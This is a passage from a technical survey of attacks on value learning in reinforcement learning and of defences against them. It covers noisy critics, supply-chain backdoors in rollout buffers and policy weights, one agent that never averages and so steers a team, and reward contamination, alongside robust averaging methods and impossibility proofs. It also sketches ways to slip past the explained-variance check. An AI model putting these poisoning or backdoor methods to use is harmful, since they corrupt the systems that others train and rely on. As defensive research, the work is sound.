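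This noise should cancel out on average because the experiment sets both γ and λ to 1, which removes the look-ahead term from the error formula and leaves only the baseline term. The collapse therefore comes mainly from variance. An episode returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, so at a success rate of 0.6 the returns have a variance of 0.24. Noise of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the variance of each advantage estimate, while noise of 10 adds 100, about 400 times the variance of the returns. The learner could not average that out in 150 training steps.

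Pan and colleagues designed their own method, EVPO, for critics that are poor by accident, but it could also serve as a defence here. For each batch it computes the critic's explained variance,

EV = 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G),

where G is the return. A perfect prediction of every return scores 1, and a critic no more useful than a constant scores 0. If the score is 0 or below, the learner ignores the critic and subtracts the batch's average return instead. On Frozen Lake without added noise, EVPO raised the best success rate from 0.611 to 0.684. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 would lower the score by about 4, so the learner would drop the critic at once.

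An attacker could get past this test. Shifting every prediction by the same amount doesn't change the variance of G − V, so the score stays the same. Shifting the predictions by 1 in one state out of a hundred would lower the score by about 0.04, and a reasonably accurate critic would still pass. In a learner with λ below 1, an error like that can bias the policy. These weaknesses follow from the definition of explained variance, but nobody appears to have tried either attack.

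Other experiments add noise to values in settings less similar to this attack. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) added noise to the estimated Q-values in a small test problem. Larger noise produced larger overestimates, as expected from the maximum in the target. The paper's method gradually replaces this maximum with the value of the action the policy actually takes next. With this method, the noise still inflated the values early in training, but they eventually settled where they would have been without the maximum. *MASTARS* (2026) uses predicted values to build extra training data for teams of agents. Randomly changing each value by up to 20% left scores between 34.50 and 35.40, compared with 30.56 without the extra data.

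Two further papers add the noise after training. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026), an agent that always took the action the critic rated highest departed from its original policy almost as soon as the critic became noisy. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses a critic only to decide when a trained policy may act. Even with noise 200 times the size of the critic's decision threshold, its agents reached the goal in every trial, but their performance dropped markedly. The contrast suggests that a corrupted critic does less harm when it has less control over the agent.

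All of these experiments used random noise. A learner that tolerates random noise of a given size may fail under a much smaller targeted attack, as in the example of the two corridors.

### Access through compromised software

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) regard attacks that require directly manipulating memory as impractical outside academic settings. They consider the software supply chain a more realistic route, because developers download reinforcement-learning components from public repositories and rarely inspect or modify them.

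The TrojanentRL attack replaces the rollout buffer, the component that holds each round of experience until the learner uses it. When the malicious version detects a white pixel in the corner of the game image, it alters the observations and rewards so that the agent learns a hidden, harmful response to the pixel, called a backdoor. The attacker never has to enter the victim's system, because the victim installs the component. Retraining from scratch doesn't help, since the same buffer corrupts the new training run.

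Across six Atari games, the backdoored agents kept 76% to 100% of normal performance when the pixel was absent and lost 41% to 100% of their return when it appeared. To show that the route is practical, Vyas and colleagues cite real incidents, including torchtriton, a malicious package that replaced a legitimate one used by test versions of the machine-learning library PyTorch.

TrojanentRL uses a malicious rollout buffer to alter rewards, but it doesn't change the critic's predictions. In many PPO implementations, the buffer also stores these predictions and computes the advantages from them, so a malicious buffer could alter the predictions just as easily. This attack is untested, but the access it requires is realistic. The reward attack in *When Critics Disagree* comes close to it, since it reads both critics' outputs but doesn't change them.

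### Why not alter the policy instead?

An attacker who can rewrite the critic can probably rewrite the policy too, which is a simpler way to cause bad behaviour. This objection is serious for actor-critic methods but hardly applies to Q-learning, where the policy just picks the action with the highest value. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) describes earlier work that computes the best way to poison a policy network's parameters directly. Vyas and colleagues' second attack, InfrectroRL, edits the weights of a trained PPO policy. It needs no training data and only minutes of computing time, and the agents took the attacker's chosen action more than 99% of the time when the trigger was present.

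One reply is that errors in values are harder to notice. Critics are often inaccurate even without an attack, so a developer who sees a bad one has an innocent explanation. When Pan and colleagues trained PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, without an attacker, the critic was less accurate than a constant prediction for roughly the first 150 steps. Developers also tend to discard the critic after training, so an inspection of the finished agent wouldn't include it.

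The traffic controller offers some support for this reply. Slooff and colleagues tried to force the wrong light directly by disturbing the choice of action in a trained controller. In a sweep of 4,520 attempts on each of two states, none succeeded, and at least 99% crashed the device, which an operator could detect. Corrupting a stored value did damage without crashing the device. But a 148-fold increase in waiting time is easy to notice, and a simple check would find an infinite value.

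Edits to a policy can also be very hard to find. Vyas and colleagues tested InfrectroRL against two defences designed to remove backdoors. In Pong, scores run from −21 to 21. The defences restored agents with an older backdoor to scores of about 20, but agents with InfrectroRL still scored about −20. No study seems to have compared how easily defenders detect tampering with values and tampering with policies, so the claim that value errors are harder to notice is unproven.

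A better reason to attack the critic is that an accurate critic helps the learner undo edits to the policy during training. It gives the bad actions negative advantages, so the learner gradually unlearns them. An attacker who keeps the critic wrong prevents this correction, and the learner's own updates then produce the bad policy. After training, only the policy is worth attacking.

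## False critic parameters sent between learning agents

An attacker that can't access another agent's stored values may still corrupt them by sending false critic parameters, which the agent averages into its own.

### How agents share a critic

Consider a team of robots moving around the same floor, each heading for its own destination. Every robot sees the full state, including where the others are, but only its own reward. The team's goal is to maximise the average of all the robots' rewards, which no single robot can observe. There is no central computer, and each robot exchanges messages only with its neighbours in a communication network.

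In consensus actor-critic learning, each agent keeps an actor, a critic and a reward model, which predicts the team's average reward. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It computes a TD error from its own reward and adjusts its critic. It also moves its reward model towards that reward.
2. It sends the new parameters of the critic and the reward model to its neighbours.
3. It replaces its own parameters with a weighted average of its own and those it received.

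The agent updates its actor with an estimate of the team's TD error, which combines the reward model's prediction with the critic's values for the current and next states.

Averaging turns private estimates into a shared one. Suppose five agents always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Each agent's update moves its estimate towards its own reward, but averaging pulls the five estimates together, so they all settle near 3. Critics can be averaged in the same way because the team's value is the average of the values that the agents' separate rewards would produce. The agents must use the same features or the same network architecture, because otherwise a given parameter would mean different things to different agents.

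### One agent that never averages

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, attack this method by making one agent skip the averaging. The attacker still trains a critic and a reward model on its own reward and sends their parameters to its neighbours, so it influences the other agents' parameters without being influenced by them.

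A simplified version with a single parameter shows why this works. Suppose five fully connected agents give one another equal weight, and the attacker's estimate has settled at a. If the four honest agents hold the estimate x and their average reward is r, one step with learning rate α changes x to

0.8(x + α(r − x)) + 0.2a.

The estimate stops changing when it equals a weighted average of the honest agents' rewards and the attacker's estimate, in which the rewards have a weight of 4α/(1 + 4α). With a learning rate of α = 0.01, the four honest agents together have a weight of about 4%, and this weight approaches zero as α does.

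Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta prove that every agent's critic and reward model converge to the attacker's. The actors learn from these, so the team's policy ends up at a local maximum of the attacker's objective, apart from approximation error. The attacker can also invent the reward it learns from, and so choose what the team will work towards.

The proof assumes exactly one attacker, which sends the same parameters to all its neighbours. It also assumes that the critics and reward models are linear with fixed features, the network is connected on average over time, rewards are bounded, and learning rates shrink towards zero, with the actors learning more slowly than the critics. These assumptions limit what the proof covers but don't make the attack difficult, since the attacker doesn't need to know the other agents' parameters or rewards. A more capable attacker could do at least as much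 damage.

The simulation used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. Five agents moved around a grid of 36 cells, and each lost reward for every collision and in proportion to its distance from its destination. After 200 training episodes without an attacker, all five had learned near-optimal policies. When one of the five was an attacker, only the attacker did well, and in the example the paper illustrates, it was the only agent to reach its destination. The theory predicts this, since an honest agent that maximises the attacker's reward only has to keep out of the attacker's way.

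The attack is also hard to notice from inside the network. The agents' reward estimates still converged, though more slowly, and the theory predicts that the agents will agree completely, but on the wrong critic.

### Trimming each parameter

The obvious defence is to limit the influence of any single message. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) does this by replacing the ordinary average with a trimmed mean. For each parameter, an agent sorts the values it received, discards the q highest and q lowest, and averages the rest.

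Suppose an agent receives 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 from honest agents and 50 from an attacker. The ordinary average is 13.25. With q = 1, the agent discards the smallest and largest values, 0.9 and 50, and averages the other two to get 1.05. Sending a million instead of 50 would give the same result, and the lowest result the attacker could force is 0.95. The average of the honest values is 1.0, so the attacker can move the result by at most 0.05. This example leaves out the agent's own value, which the full rule includes and never discards.

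An attacker can get a false value past the filter by choosing one that isn't extreme. If it sends 1.05, the agent discards the honest values 0.9 and 1.1 and keeps the false one. But because 1.05 lies between the two discarded values, it equals a weighted average of them, with a quarter of the weight on 0.9 and three-quarters on 1.1. The attacker has therefore only changed how much weight each honest agent gets. This is the central idea of the proof, and it also explains why some error remains.

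Wu and colleagues study the critic alone, with a fixed policy and linear features. Their attackers may collude and send anything they like. The guarantee has two conditions:

- **Number of attackers.** Each honest agent must set q to at least the number of attackers among its neighbours, and to less than a third of the number of honest ones. An agent with one attacking neighbour therefore needs at least four honest neighbours.
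- **Connectivity.** Remove all the attackers, and then any q further incoming links from each honest agent. Whichever links go, at least one agent must still have a route to all the others.

Under these conditions the honest agents reach agreement, and their critics come close to the one they would have learned without an attack. The bound on the remaining error is proportional to the variance of the honest agents' rewards. If they all receive the same reward, changing how much each agent counts makes no difference, and the error vanishes.

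The error bound also depends on the network. In a fully connected network with N honest agents and B attackers, the bound contains the factor B/(N − B) when q = B. With two attackers, this factor is 0.4 for seven honest agents and 0.02 for a hundred. Sparse networks do worse because each agent has fewer values left after trimming.

The method uses TD(λ), in which each TD error also adjusts the values of earlier states, and λ controls how far back the adjustment reaches. For GAE, raising λ reduced the influence of a false value in the next state. Here it has a drawback, because the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γλ)², which at γ = 0.99 grows from 1 at λ = 0 to about 84 at λ = 0.9. But a higher λ also lets linear features approximate the values more accurately, so Wu and colleagues recommend a low λ only when the agents' rewards differ greatly or the network is sparse.

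In the main test, seven honest agents and two attackers formed a fully connected network, with q = 2. The agents again had to reach separate destinations without colliding, and they evaluated a random policy. The attackers sent their true parameters with the signs reversed. Ordinary averaging failed, while the trimmed mean remained accurate. The same happened in ten randomly generated networks of nine agents. The main test just misses the condition on attackers, because each honest agent had six honest neighbours and a third of six is exactly two, not more. The method can therefore work somewhat outside the range the proof covers, at least against this simple attack.

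### Filtering errors instead of parameters

Trimming parameters one at a time has a weakness, because a prediction depends on all of them together. Figura, Lin and colleagues illustrate this in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* with three honest agents and one attacker, all connected. The environment moves at random between state 0 and state 1. The honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1. They try to learn the average reward with two parameters, a constant that applies in both states and a slope that applies only in state 1. The correct values are 2 for the constant and −4 for the slope.

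The attacker always sends a constant of 5 and a slope of −10. Every agent discards both numbers as outliers, but it also discards the lowest honest constant, which raises the average constant slightly, and the highest honest slope, which lowers the average slope. In state 1 the two changes partly cancel, so the agents' own rewards do little to correct them. In state 0 the prediction depends only on the constant, so it includes the whole increase.

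In the simulation by Figura, Lin and colleagues, the estimate for state 0 rose above every honest agent's reward. The table gives the long-run averages, calculated from the update rules assuming each agent sorts all four values, including its own.

| | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents' rewards | 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1 |
| Correct average | 2 | −2 |
| Estimate after trimming parameters | 3.5 | −2.5 |
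| Estimate after trimming errors | 2.5 | −2.5 |

With trimmed parameters, the slope settles at −6, although each honest agent would have learned −4 on its own. Trimming keeps every update within the range of the honest agents' current values, but that range can drift a little at each step. The problem arises when features are correlated (they tend to be active in the same states), because errors in one parameter can then hide errors in another.

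The last row of the table comes from the projection-based method, which filters errors in the predictions. All agents know the features φ of the current state, and a local update always moves the critic's parameters along φ by an amount proportional to the TD error. An agent with parameters v can therefore estimate the TD error of a neighbour that sends the parameters v′:

estimated error = φ·(v′ − v) / (α‖φ‖²),

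where α is the learning rate. The estimate is exact once the agents' parameters agree. Each agent then does the following:

1. It estimates one error for each neighbour.
2. It discards up to H errors above its own and up to H below its own, where H is the largest number of attackers it wants to tolerate.
3. It averages the rest and updates its own critic with the result.

This filter reduces all the parameters an attacker sends to a single number for the current state. The attacker can no longer raise one parameter and lower another so that the change looks harmless in one state but does damage in others. The agents apply the same filter to their reward models.

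The formula also shows that the rewards are not very private. Once the parameters agree, an agent that knows a neighbour's TD error can subtract the predicted values and obtain the neighbour's reward. It still can't tell whether the neighbour really received that reward.

**Conditions.** The proof assumes that the network contains at most H attackers and is (2H + 1)-robust. A network is k-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member that receives messages from at least k agents outside it. Trimming can remove up to 2H of those messages, so at least one from outside the group remains. To tolerate one attacker, the network must be 3-robust, which takes at least five agents even when all of them are connected. Four are too few because they can be split into two pairs, where each agent has only two neighbours outside its pair.

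Robustness is hard to check in large networks. Lee and Panagou (2026) point out in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

If the conditions hold and the attackers' behaviour eventually stabilises, the honest agents' policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local maximum of their average return. For the critic, the size of this neighbourhood depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ, as with the trimmed mean, and shrinks to a point if the rewards are identical. The method protects only the learning, so an attacker can still lower another robot's return by blocking its path.

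**Neural networks.** The proof covers only linear critics, whose features never change. In a neural network, the hidden layers learn the features, so the deep version has to combine the agents' hidden layers too. It applies the ordinary trimmed mean to each hidden parameter and filters errors only in the output layer. The hidden layers may therefore still have the weakness of trimming each parameter separately.

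Figura, Lin and colleagues tested the deep version with five agents on the same kind of grid, for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps. In three of the four cases, one of the agents was an attacker. The researchers repeated each case five times, with H = 0 (no trimming) and H = 1.

| Attacker | What it sends | Honest agents, H = 0 | Honest agents, H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing false | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
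| Greedy | Parameters learned only from its own reward | Maximise the attacker's objective | Maximise the team's return |
| Faulty | The same constant parameters every time | Perform poorly | Largely unaffected |
| Strategic | Parameters trained to minimise the honest agents' rewards | Learn to lower their own returns | Near-optimal |

The greedy attacker is essentially the one that never averages, so this is good evidence that the defence stops the original attack. The case without an attacker also suggests that trimming does little harm to performance on this task. However, the experiment compares trimming with no trimming, so it doesn't show whether filtering errors works better than trimming every parameter in a neural network. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 30 units. The paper plots the returns without listing their values, so the recovered share can't be calculated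 precisely, though "near-optimal" suggests it was close to 1.

### What no defence can recover

Both defences leave an error that grows as the honest agents' rewards differ more. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can remove this error in general. If even one agent may be an attacker, the honest agents can't be sure of learning the value function for the unweighted average of their own rewards.

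The proof uses four agents that report rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, one of which may be an attacker. If the attacker is agent 1, the honest agents' average reward is 3, and if it is agent 4, the average is 2. If the attacker follows the learning algorithm perfectly, agents 2 and 3 receive the same messages in both cases, so they must learn the same value function. That function is wrong in at least one case, because with γ = 0.9 the correct values are 30 and 20 respectively.

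The other agents can't detect the attacker in this proof, because an invented reward produces the same messages as an unusual but genuine one. Better filters therefore don't help, and neither do more connections, even if every agent can communicate with every other. The result holds whether the agents store values in tables or use function approximation.

Hairi and colleagues then consider an easier goal, in which the agents learn the value function for some weighted average of the honest agents' rewards. They also prove that if there may be up to f attackers, no algorithm can guarantee that more than N − f of the N honest agents have a positive weight.

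For example, suppose the four reported rewards are 1, 2, 2 and 4. If agent 4 is the attacker, the honest rewards are 1, 2 and 2, and any weighted average of them lies between 1 and 2. If agent 1 is the attacker, any weighted average of the honest rewards lies between 2 and 4. Agents 2 and 3 can't tell which case they are in, so the only safe answer is 2. But if agent 4 is the attacker, an answer of 2 gives agent 1 no weight, even though it is honest.

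This matters most in a team whose members have different jobs. In the navigation task, only an agent's own reward depends on whether it reaches its destination. If that reward has no weight, nothing in the team's objective favours the agent's arrival. An honest agent with an unusual reward is the most likely to lose its influence, because its messages look most like an attacker's.

The hardness result is consistent with the earlier guarantees. Hairi and colleagues describe the work on trimmed-mean TD learning as implicitly assuming identical rewards, but the 2020 analysis by Wu and colleagues allows rewards to differ and accepts an error in return. When the honest agents share the same reward, every weighted average of their rewards is the same, and the obstacle disappears. For the same reason, agents that sample a common reward can safely use robust averages of it, and poisoned critics in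 federated learning, where participants usually train on copies of one task, are a different problem.

N − f is an upper limit, and Hairi and colleagues don't show that an algorithm can always reach it. Their own method also uses a trimmed mean, and they prove only that, with it, the honest agents come to agree when the critic has a single feature. They note that the agreed value may keep changing.

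Their experiment goes well beyond this proof, with ten agents, two of them attackers, evaluating a random policy using 40 features. The attackers sent random parameters or used one of two attacks designed to defeat particular defences. The trimmed mean performed best overall. Even under an attack aimed at trimming, its prediction error was comparable to that of ordinary averaging with no attackers. This suggests that the drift in the two-state example is not always serious in practice, although the experiment measured only predictions, not the policies agents would learn from them.

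The same experiment included Krum, a rule that selects the set of parameters closest to most of the others. Under all three attacks, agents using Krum agreed closely with one another but had large prediction errors. A defender monitoring only disagreement between agents would have missed these errors.

### Comparing copies of a message

The hardness result doesn't apply if every agent is honest and the attacker can only tamper with messages in transit. Lee and Panagou use this assumption to recover the critic exactly. In their model, an attacker can alter or block up to F transmissions at each time step, and can target different ones each time.

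Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, which forward them to their own neighbours, so an agent may receive several copies of the same parameters by different routes. It accepts the parameters only if enough copies are identical. It then averages the accepted parameters as usual, without trimming.

With four fully connected agents, for example, each agent's parameters reach every other agent by three routes, one direct and one through each of the remaining two agents. If the attacker can alter only one transmission per step, at least two of the three copies arrive intact. An agent that requires two identical copies therefore always accepts the true parameters and never accepts false ones.

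In larger networks, two agents are well connected if at least r routes of one or two links join them, where r is more than 2F. The well-connected pairs must link the whole network together, and every other pair must have at most r − 2F − 1 such routes. The gap between r and r − 2F − 1 ensures that both agents in a pair accept each other's parameters or neither does. Without it, an attacker could make one agent accept parameters from another that doesn't accept its parameters in return, which would give some agents more influence than others. This condition is quick to check, unlike robustness.

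With linear critics, the honest agents then converge to the same critics, reward models and policies as they would without an attack, even if their rewards differ. This requires extra communication, because each agent has to forward all its neighbours' parameters at every step.

This defence wouldn't stop the agent that never averages. That agent sends a false critic from the start, so all the copies would match and the other agents would accept it. A network with both dishonest members and tampered links would also need some form of trimming, and would again lose the exact guarantee.

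Lee and Panagou also apply the method to neural networks, in a task where several robots must move into formation. The filter works unchanged on deep critics because it can check any kind of parameter for identical copies. The convergence proof doesn't extend to deep critics, because averaging the parameters of two neural networks doesn't necessarily produce a network that predicts the average of their outputs.

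## Corrupted rewards and value learning that withstands them

An attacker who can change an agent's rewards can corrupt its value function without access to its memory or messages, because the agent's own updates add the resulting error to its value estimates and pass it back to earlier states.

In the two-step example, suppose a Q-learning agent has learned the correct values: 4 for short, 9 for long and 10 for the only action in state B. On one visit to B, an attacker changes the reward from 10 to −990. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the action in B becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−990) = −90. The next time the agent goes long, the value of long becomes 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × (−90) = 0. The agent now prefers short, although the attacker changed no reward in state A. Like any underrated action, long can recover only if the agent explores. If B had a second action worth 9, the −90 would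 not have affected the values in A, because the learning target uses the highest action value in the next state.

### A few false rewards of any size

Huang and Zhu's bound limits the damage from an attacker who changes rewards slightly. Other attackers control only a few rewards but can set them to anything. The Huber contamination model, named after the statistician Peter Huber, describes this situation. Each reward is genuine with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it comes from a distribution that the attacker chooses. (The Huber loss, which some methods use to train on fixed datasets, is a separate idea.)

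Suppose the true reward is 1 at every step, and the attacker replaces 1% of rewards with −1,000. The average reward becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01. With γ = 0.9, the value of continuing forever is ten times the average reward, so it falls from 10 to −90.1.

In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) prove that ordinary Q-learning ends up with such values. Their proof uses the Bellman operator, which replaces every entry in a table with its expected learning target. The correct table is the operator's fixed point, the one table it leaves unchanged. Contamination changes the average reward inside the operator, which gives it a different fixed point. Q-learning converges to that one, as if the contaminated averages were the true rewards. The average TD error still shrinks to zero, so a defender who monitors only that average won't detect the contamination.

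The new fixed point can be arbitrarily far from the correct one. In the example that proves this, going left from the first state gives a reward of d, going right gives −d, and what follows has the same value either way. In a fraction ε of rounds, the attacker replaces the reward for left with −C and the reward for right with C. The average reward for left becomes (1 − ε)d − εC. With d = 1 and ε = 0.01, any C above 99 makes right look better. A C of 999 lowers the average for left from 1 to −9 and raises the average for right from −1 to 9. The attacker can make up for a smaller ε with a larger C. If one reward in a million is false, a C of a million reverses the choice.

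### Estimating each reward from its history

The robust version of Q-learning never uses a single observed reward directly. It assumes a simulator that supplies a new reward and next state for every pair of state and action in every round. For each pair, the learner then does the following:

1. It adds the observed reward to the pair's history and splits the history into two halves.
2. It uses one half to find a low and a high cut-off. A fraction 8ε of the rewards lies beyond each cut-off, plus an allowance that shrinks as the history grows.
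3. In the other half, it moves every reward beyond a cut-off to that cut-off, and then takes the average.
4. If the average is larger in size than a set threshold, it reduces it to the threshold.
5. It makes the ordinary Q-learning update with this estimate in place of the observed reward.

In the running example, both cut-offs equal 1 once the history is long enough. The learner then raises each −1,000 to 1, so the estimate is 1 and the value settles at 10.

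The estimate is close to the true average only with high probability, but the convergence proof needs values that always stay within a fixed range. The threshold in step 4 keeps them in that range even when the estimate is far off. It depends on ε, on the number of rounds, and on r̄, a known bound on the size of genuine rewards.

Maity and Mitra allow a stronger attacker than the Huber model does, one who sees everything the learner sees and chooses which rounds to corrupt. At every point in training, the attacker can have corrupted at most a fraction ε of the rounds so far. With ε = 1%, none of the first 99 rounds can be corrupted, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attack concentrated at the start of training.

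If ε is below 1/16, then after T rounds, with high probability, the largest error in the table is at most

d₀/T + Õ(r̄/((1 − γ)^2.5 √T)) + O(r̄√ε/(1 − γ)),

where d₀ is the initial error, O hides constants and Õ also hides logarithms. The first two terms shrink with more data, at a rate that matches the best results for Q-learning without an attack. The last term remains however long the agent trains. It doesn't depend on C, so the attacker gains nothing by making false rewards larger. The square root makes it fall slowly, though: to reduce this term tenfold, the share of false rewards has to fall a hundredfold.

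The paper reports no experiments, and the constants in the algorithm are large. With a table of 64 entries, as in Frozen Lake, 10,000 rounds, ε = 1% and 95% confidence, the formula as written puts the low cut-off above the high one until each entry has a history of about 1,050 rewards.

### One continuous stream of experience

An agent outside a simulator gets a single stream of experience and can't sample every action in every state at once. Each step in the stream depends on the one before, which researchers call Markovian data. Most robust estimators assume independent samples, but *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) adapts one to Markovian data. Its critic uses linear features and TD(0), the one-step version of TD learning, to evaluate a fixed policy.

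Without a defence, Huber contamination makes this critic's parameters converge to (1 − ε) times the correct ones plus ε times a vector that depends on the false rewards. By choosing those rewards, the attacker can make the critic converge to any parameters it can represent, and so can choose its final predictions rather than only make them less accurate.

The defence, Robust-TD, relies on the structure of the update. One part depends on the features of the current and next states, which the attacker can't change. The other part is the reward multiplied by the current state's features. Robust-TD replaces only that second part with an estimate of its long-run average, which it computes as follows:

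1. For each feature, it records the product of feature and reward at every step so far.
2. It keeps only every τ-th record, so that the remaining ones are almost independent. The gap τ grows with the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes before the agent's starting state stops mattering.
3. It divides these records into buckets, averages each bucket and takes the median of the averages.
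4. If the estimates for all the features are together too large, it sets them to 0 for that step.

A false reward of a million badly distorts the average of its bucket, but it barely affects the median of the bucket averages as long as most of the other buckets are clean. The algorithm uses at least twelve times as many buckets as the expected number of false records. Estimating each state's reward separately instead would take memory for every state, which linear features are meant to avoid.

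After T steps, the expected squared distance between the learned and the correct parameters is at most

Õ(τ̄σ²G/T) + O(εσ₁²G), with G = K/(ω²(1 − γ)²).

Here τ̄ is a mixing time, K is the number of features, and σ and σ₁ depend on the size and variance of the genuine rewards; σ also depends on the correct and initial parameters. Without contamination, the rate matches earlier results for ordinary TD learning up to logarithmic factors. Contamination leaves a squared error proportional to ε, so the error itself is proportional to √ε, as in robust Q-learning.

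The quantity ω measures how well the agent's experience covers the features. When values are stored in a table, ω is the share of time the agent spends in its least visited state. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the bound on the remaining error grows tenfold. A rarely visited state is plausibly easier to corrupt because there is little genuine data to offset the corrupted rewards, but Maity and Mitra haven't proved that the dependence on ω is unavoidable.

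Robust-TD was tested on an artificial problem with 100 states, ten features and γ = 0.5. Genuine average rewards lay between 0 and 5, so no correct value exceeded 10. The attacker injected a signal of 100,000 into one reward in a thousand. This raises the average reward by about 100, and would raise every value by about 200 if the values were stored in a table. Ordinary TD learning settled far from the correct parameters, while Robust-TD stayed close to them at every contamination rate tested. The remaining error grew with the noise in the genuine rewards. Because the policy never changed, the test did not measure returns, so it cannot show what share of lost return the method recovers.

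### Why some error always remains

More data can't remove the √ε term, because two different tasks can produce identical contaminated rewards. Maity and Mitra prove this with a single-state task. The table shows their construction for ε = 0.01 and genuine rewards with a variance of at most 1.

| Reward | Genuine, task 1 | Genuine, task 2 | Observed under attack, either task |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.25% | Never | 0.5% |
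| 0 | 99.75% | 99.75% | 99% |
| −10 | Never | 0.25% | 0.5% |

In task 1 the attacker mostly adds false penalties, and in task 2 it mostly adds false prizes, so the observed rewards have the same distribution in both. With γ = 0.9, the correct value is about +0.25 in task 1 and −0.25 in task 2. A learner must give the same value estimate for the same data, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the tasks. Hairi and colleagues' proof about honest agents with unusual rewards uses the same argument.

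In general, the unavoidable error is proportional to ρ√ε/(1 − γ), where ρ² is the largest variance that genuine rewards may have. The guarantee for Robust-TD depends on ε, ρ and γ in the same way, so a better algorithm could improve only the other factors.

The proof relies on genuine rewards that are rare and large, which many tasks don't have. If a learner knows that every genuine reward lies between −1 and 1, it can clip all rewards to that range, which limits the shift in the average to 2ε. In the running example, the attacker could then do no better than replace 1 with −1, which would lower the average to 0.98 and the value from 10 to 9.8. When ε is small, clipping gives a better guarantee than either robust algorithm, with almost no extra memory or computation. In the Q-learning paper, Maity and Mitra consider a similar rule that ignores any reward beyond the known bound, and point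 out that it can fail when genuine rewards have no such bound. The robust estimators are worth their extra memory and computation in those tasks.

### How far the guarantees reach

Both algorithms require the contamination rate, or an upper limit on it, in advance. They also require limits on the average and variance of the genuine rewards, though the rewards themselves can be unbounded. The Q-learning result has a limit of 1/16 because at that rate 8ε is one half, and nothing remains between the cut-offs. The model in the TD result allows any ε below one half, but the condition linking the number of buckets to the amount of data can hold only if ε is below 1/48, or about 2%.

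In both papers, the attacker changes only rewards. If the attacker also falsified the next state, the false value would enter through the bootstrapped part of the target, which neither algorithm filters.

The proofs cover tables and linear critics, and neither paper tests a deep network. The methods are not straightforward to extend to one. Robust Q-learning needs a history of rewards for each state and action, but an agent that learns from camera images rarely sees the same state twice. Robust-TD averages over records from all of training, so it can't use the features of a deep critic, which change as it learns.

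### Small changes to every reward

Clipping and robust averaging don't help when the attacker can change every reward a little. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can raise or lower each reward by up to Δ. The attacker knows the environment, sees the learner's Q-table and wants the agent to adopt a chosen target policy.

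They prove that a bound like Huang and Zhu's holds even when the attacker reacts to the learner at every step. Every learned value eventually stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of the correct one, though the values may never settle. To prove this, they compare the learner with two hypothetical learners that have the same experience, one with Δ added to every reward and one with Δ subtracted. The real learner's values always lie between theirs.

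This bound and three further results give four thresholds for Δ. Zhang and colleagues illustrate them with a row of five states and γ = 0.9. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost state.

| Limit on each change | Guaranteed result | Threshold in this task |
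|---|---|---|
| Below Δ₁ | The agent ends up with the optimal policy | 0.0069 |
| Below Δ₂ | The attacker can't hold the agent to the target policy | 0.0069 |
| Above Δ₃ | An attack that ignores the learner's current values succeeds | 0.132 |
| Above Δ₄ | An attack that adapts to the learner succeeds quickly | 1 |

The thresholds depend mainly on the margin between actions. Δ₁ is (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest margin between the best action and the next best in any state. Δ₃ is (1 + γ)/2 times the largest amount by which a target action falls short of the best alternative. In the leftmost state, going right is worth about 0.139 more than hitting the wall, which gives a Δ₁ of 0.0069 and a Δ₃ of 0.132. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest designing rewards so that good actions are much better than bad ones. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the margins but would help only if the attacker's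 limit didn't grow too.

The theory does not cover the range between Δ₂ and Δ₃. In this task Δ₃ is 19 times Δ₂, and at γ = 0.99 the same formulas would make it 199 times as large. Attacks in the experiments succeeded with a limit of 0.1, which is below Δ₃, so safety probably ends well below that threshold. However, the learner used a constant learning rate of 0.9, while the theorems assume a rate that shrinks towards zero.

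With a limit of 0.2, the attack that ignores the learner's values left the agent off the target policy for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps. With a limit of 1, the adaptive attack left it off the target policy for only about 30. The slower attack has to wait until the agent reaches the leftmost state by chance. An agent that prefers to go right seldom does so, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the length of the row. The adaptive attack first uses false rewards to lead the agent to the state farthest from the start and teaches it the target action there. It then moves on to the next state without undoing what the agent has learned. This is fast only if the attacker targets a small number of states.

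Zhang and colleagues also attacked a deep Q-network (DQN) agent that had already learned to balance a pole on a moving cart for the maximum of 200 steps. The agent earned a reward of 1 for every step and kept training during the attack. One attack subtracted 1.1 from every reward, so each step earned −0.1 and the agent could get a higher total by dropping the pole early. In the other, a second reinforcement learner chose the false rewards, and the agent's performance fell much faster. The researchers froze every layer of the network except the last to keep the attacker's problem small. They did not test any defence. Other researchers have poisoned the rewards of deep policy-gradient agents, which learn differently.

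### Which policies an attacker can teach cheaply

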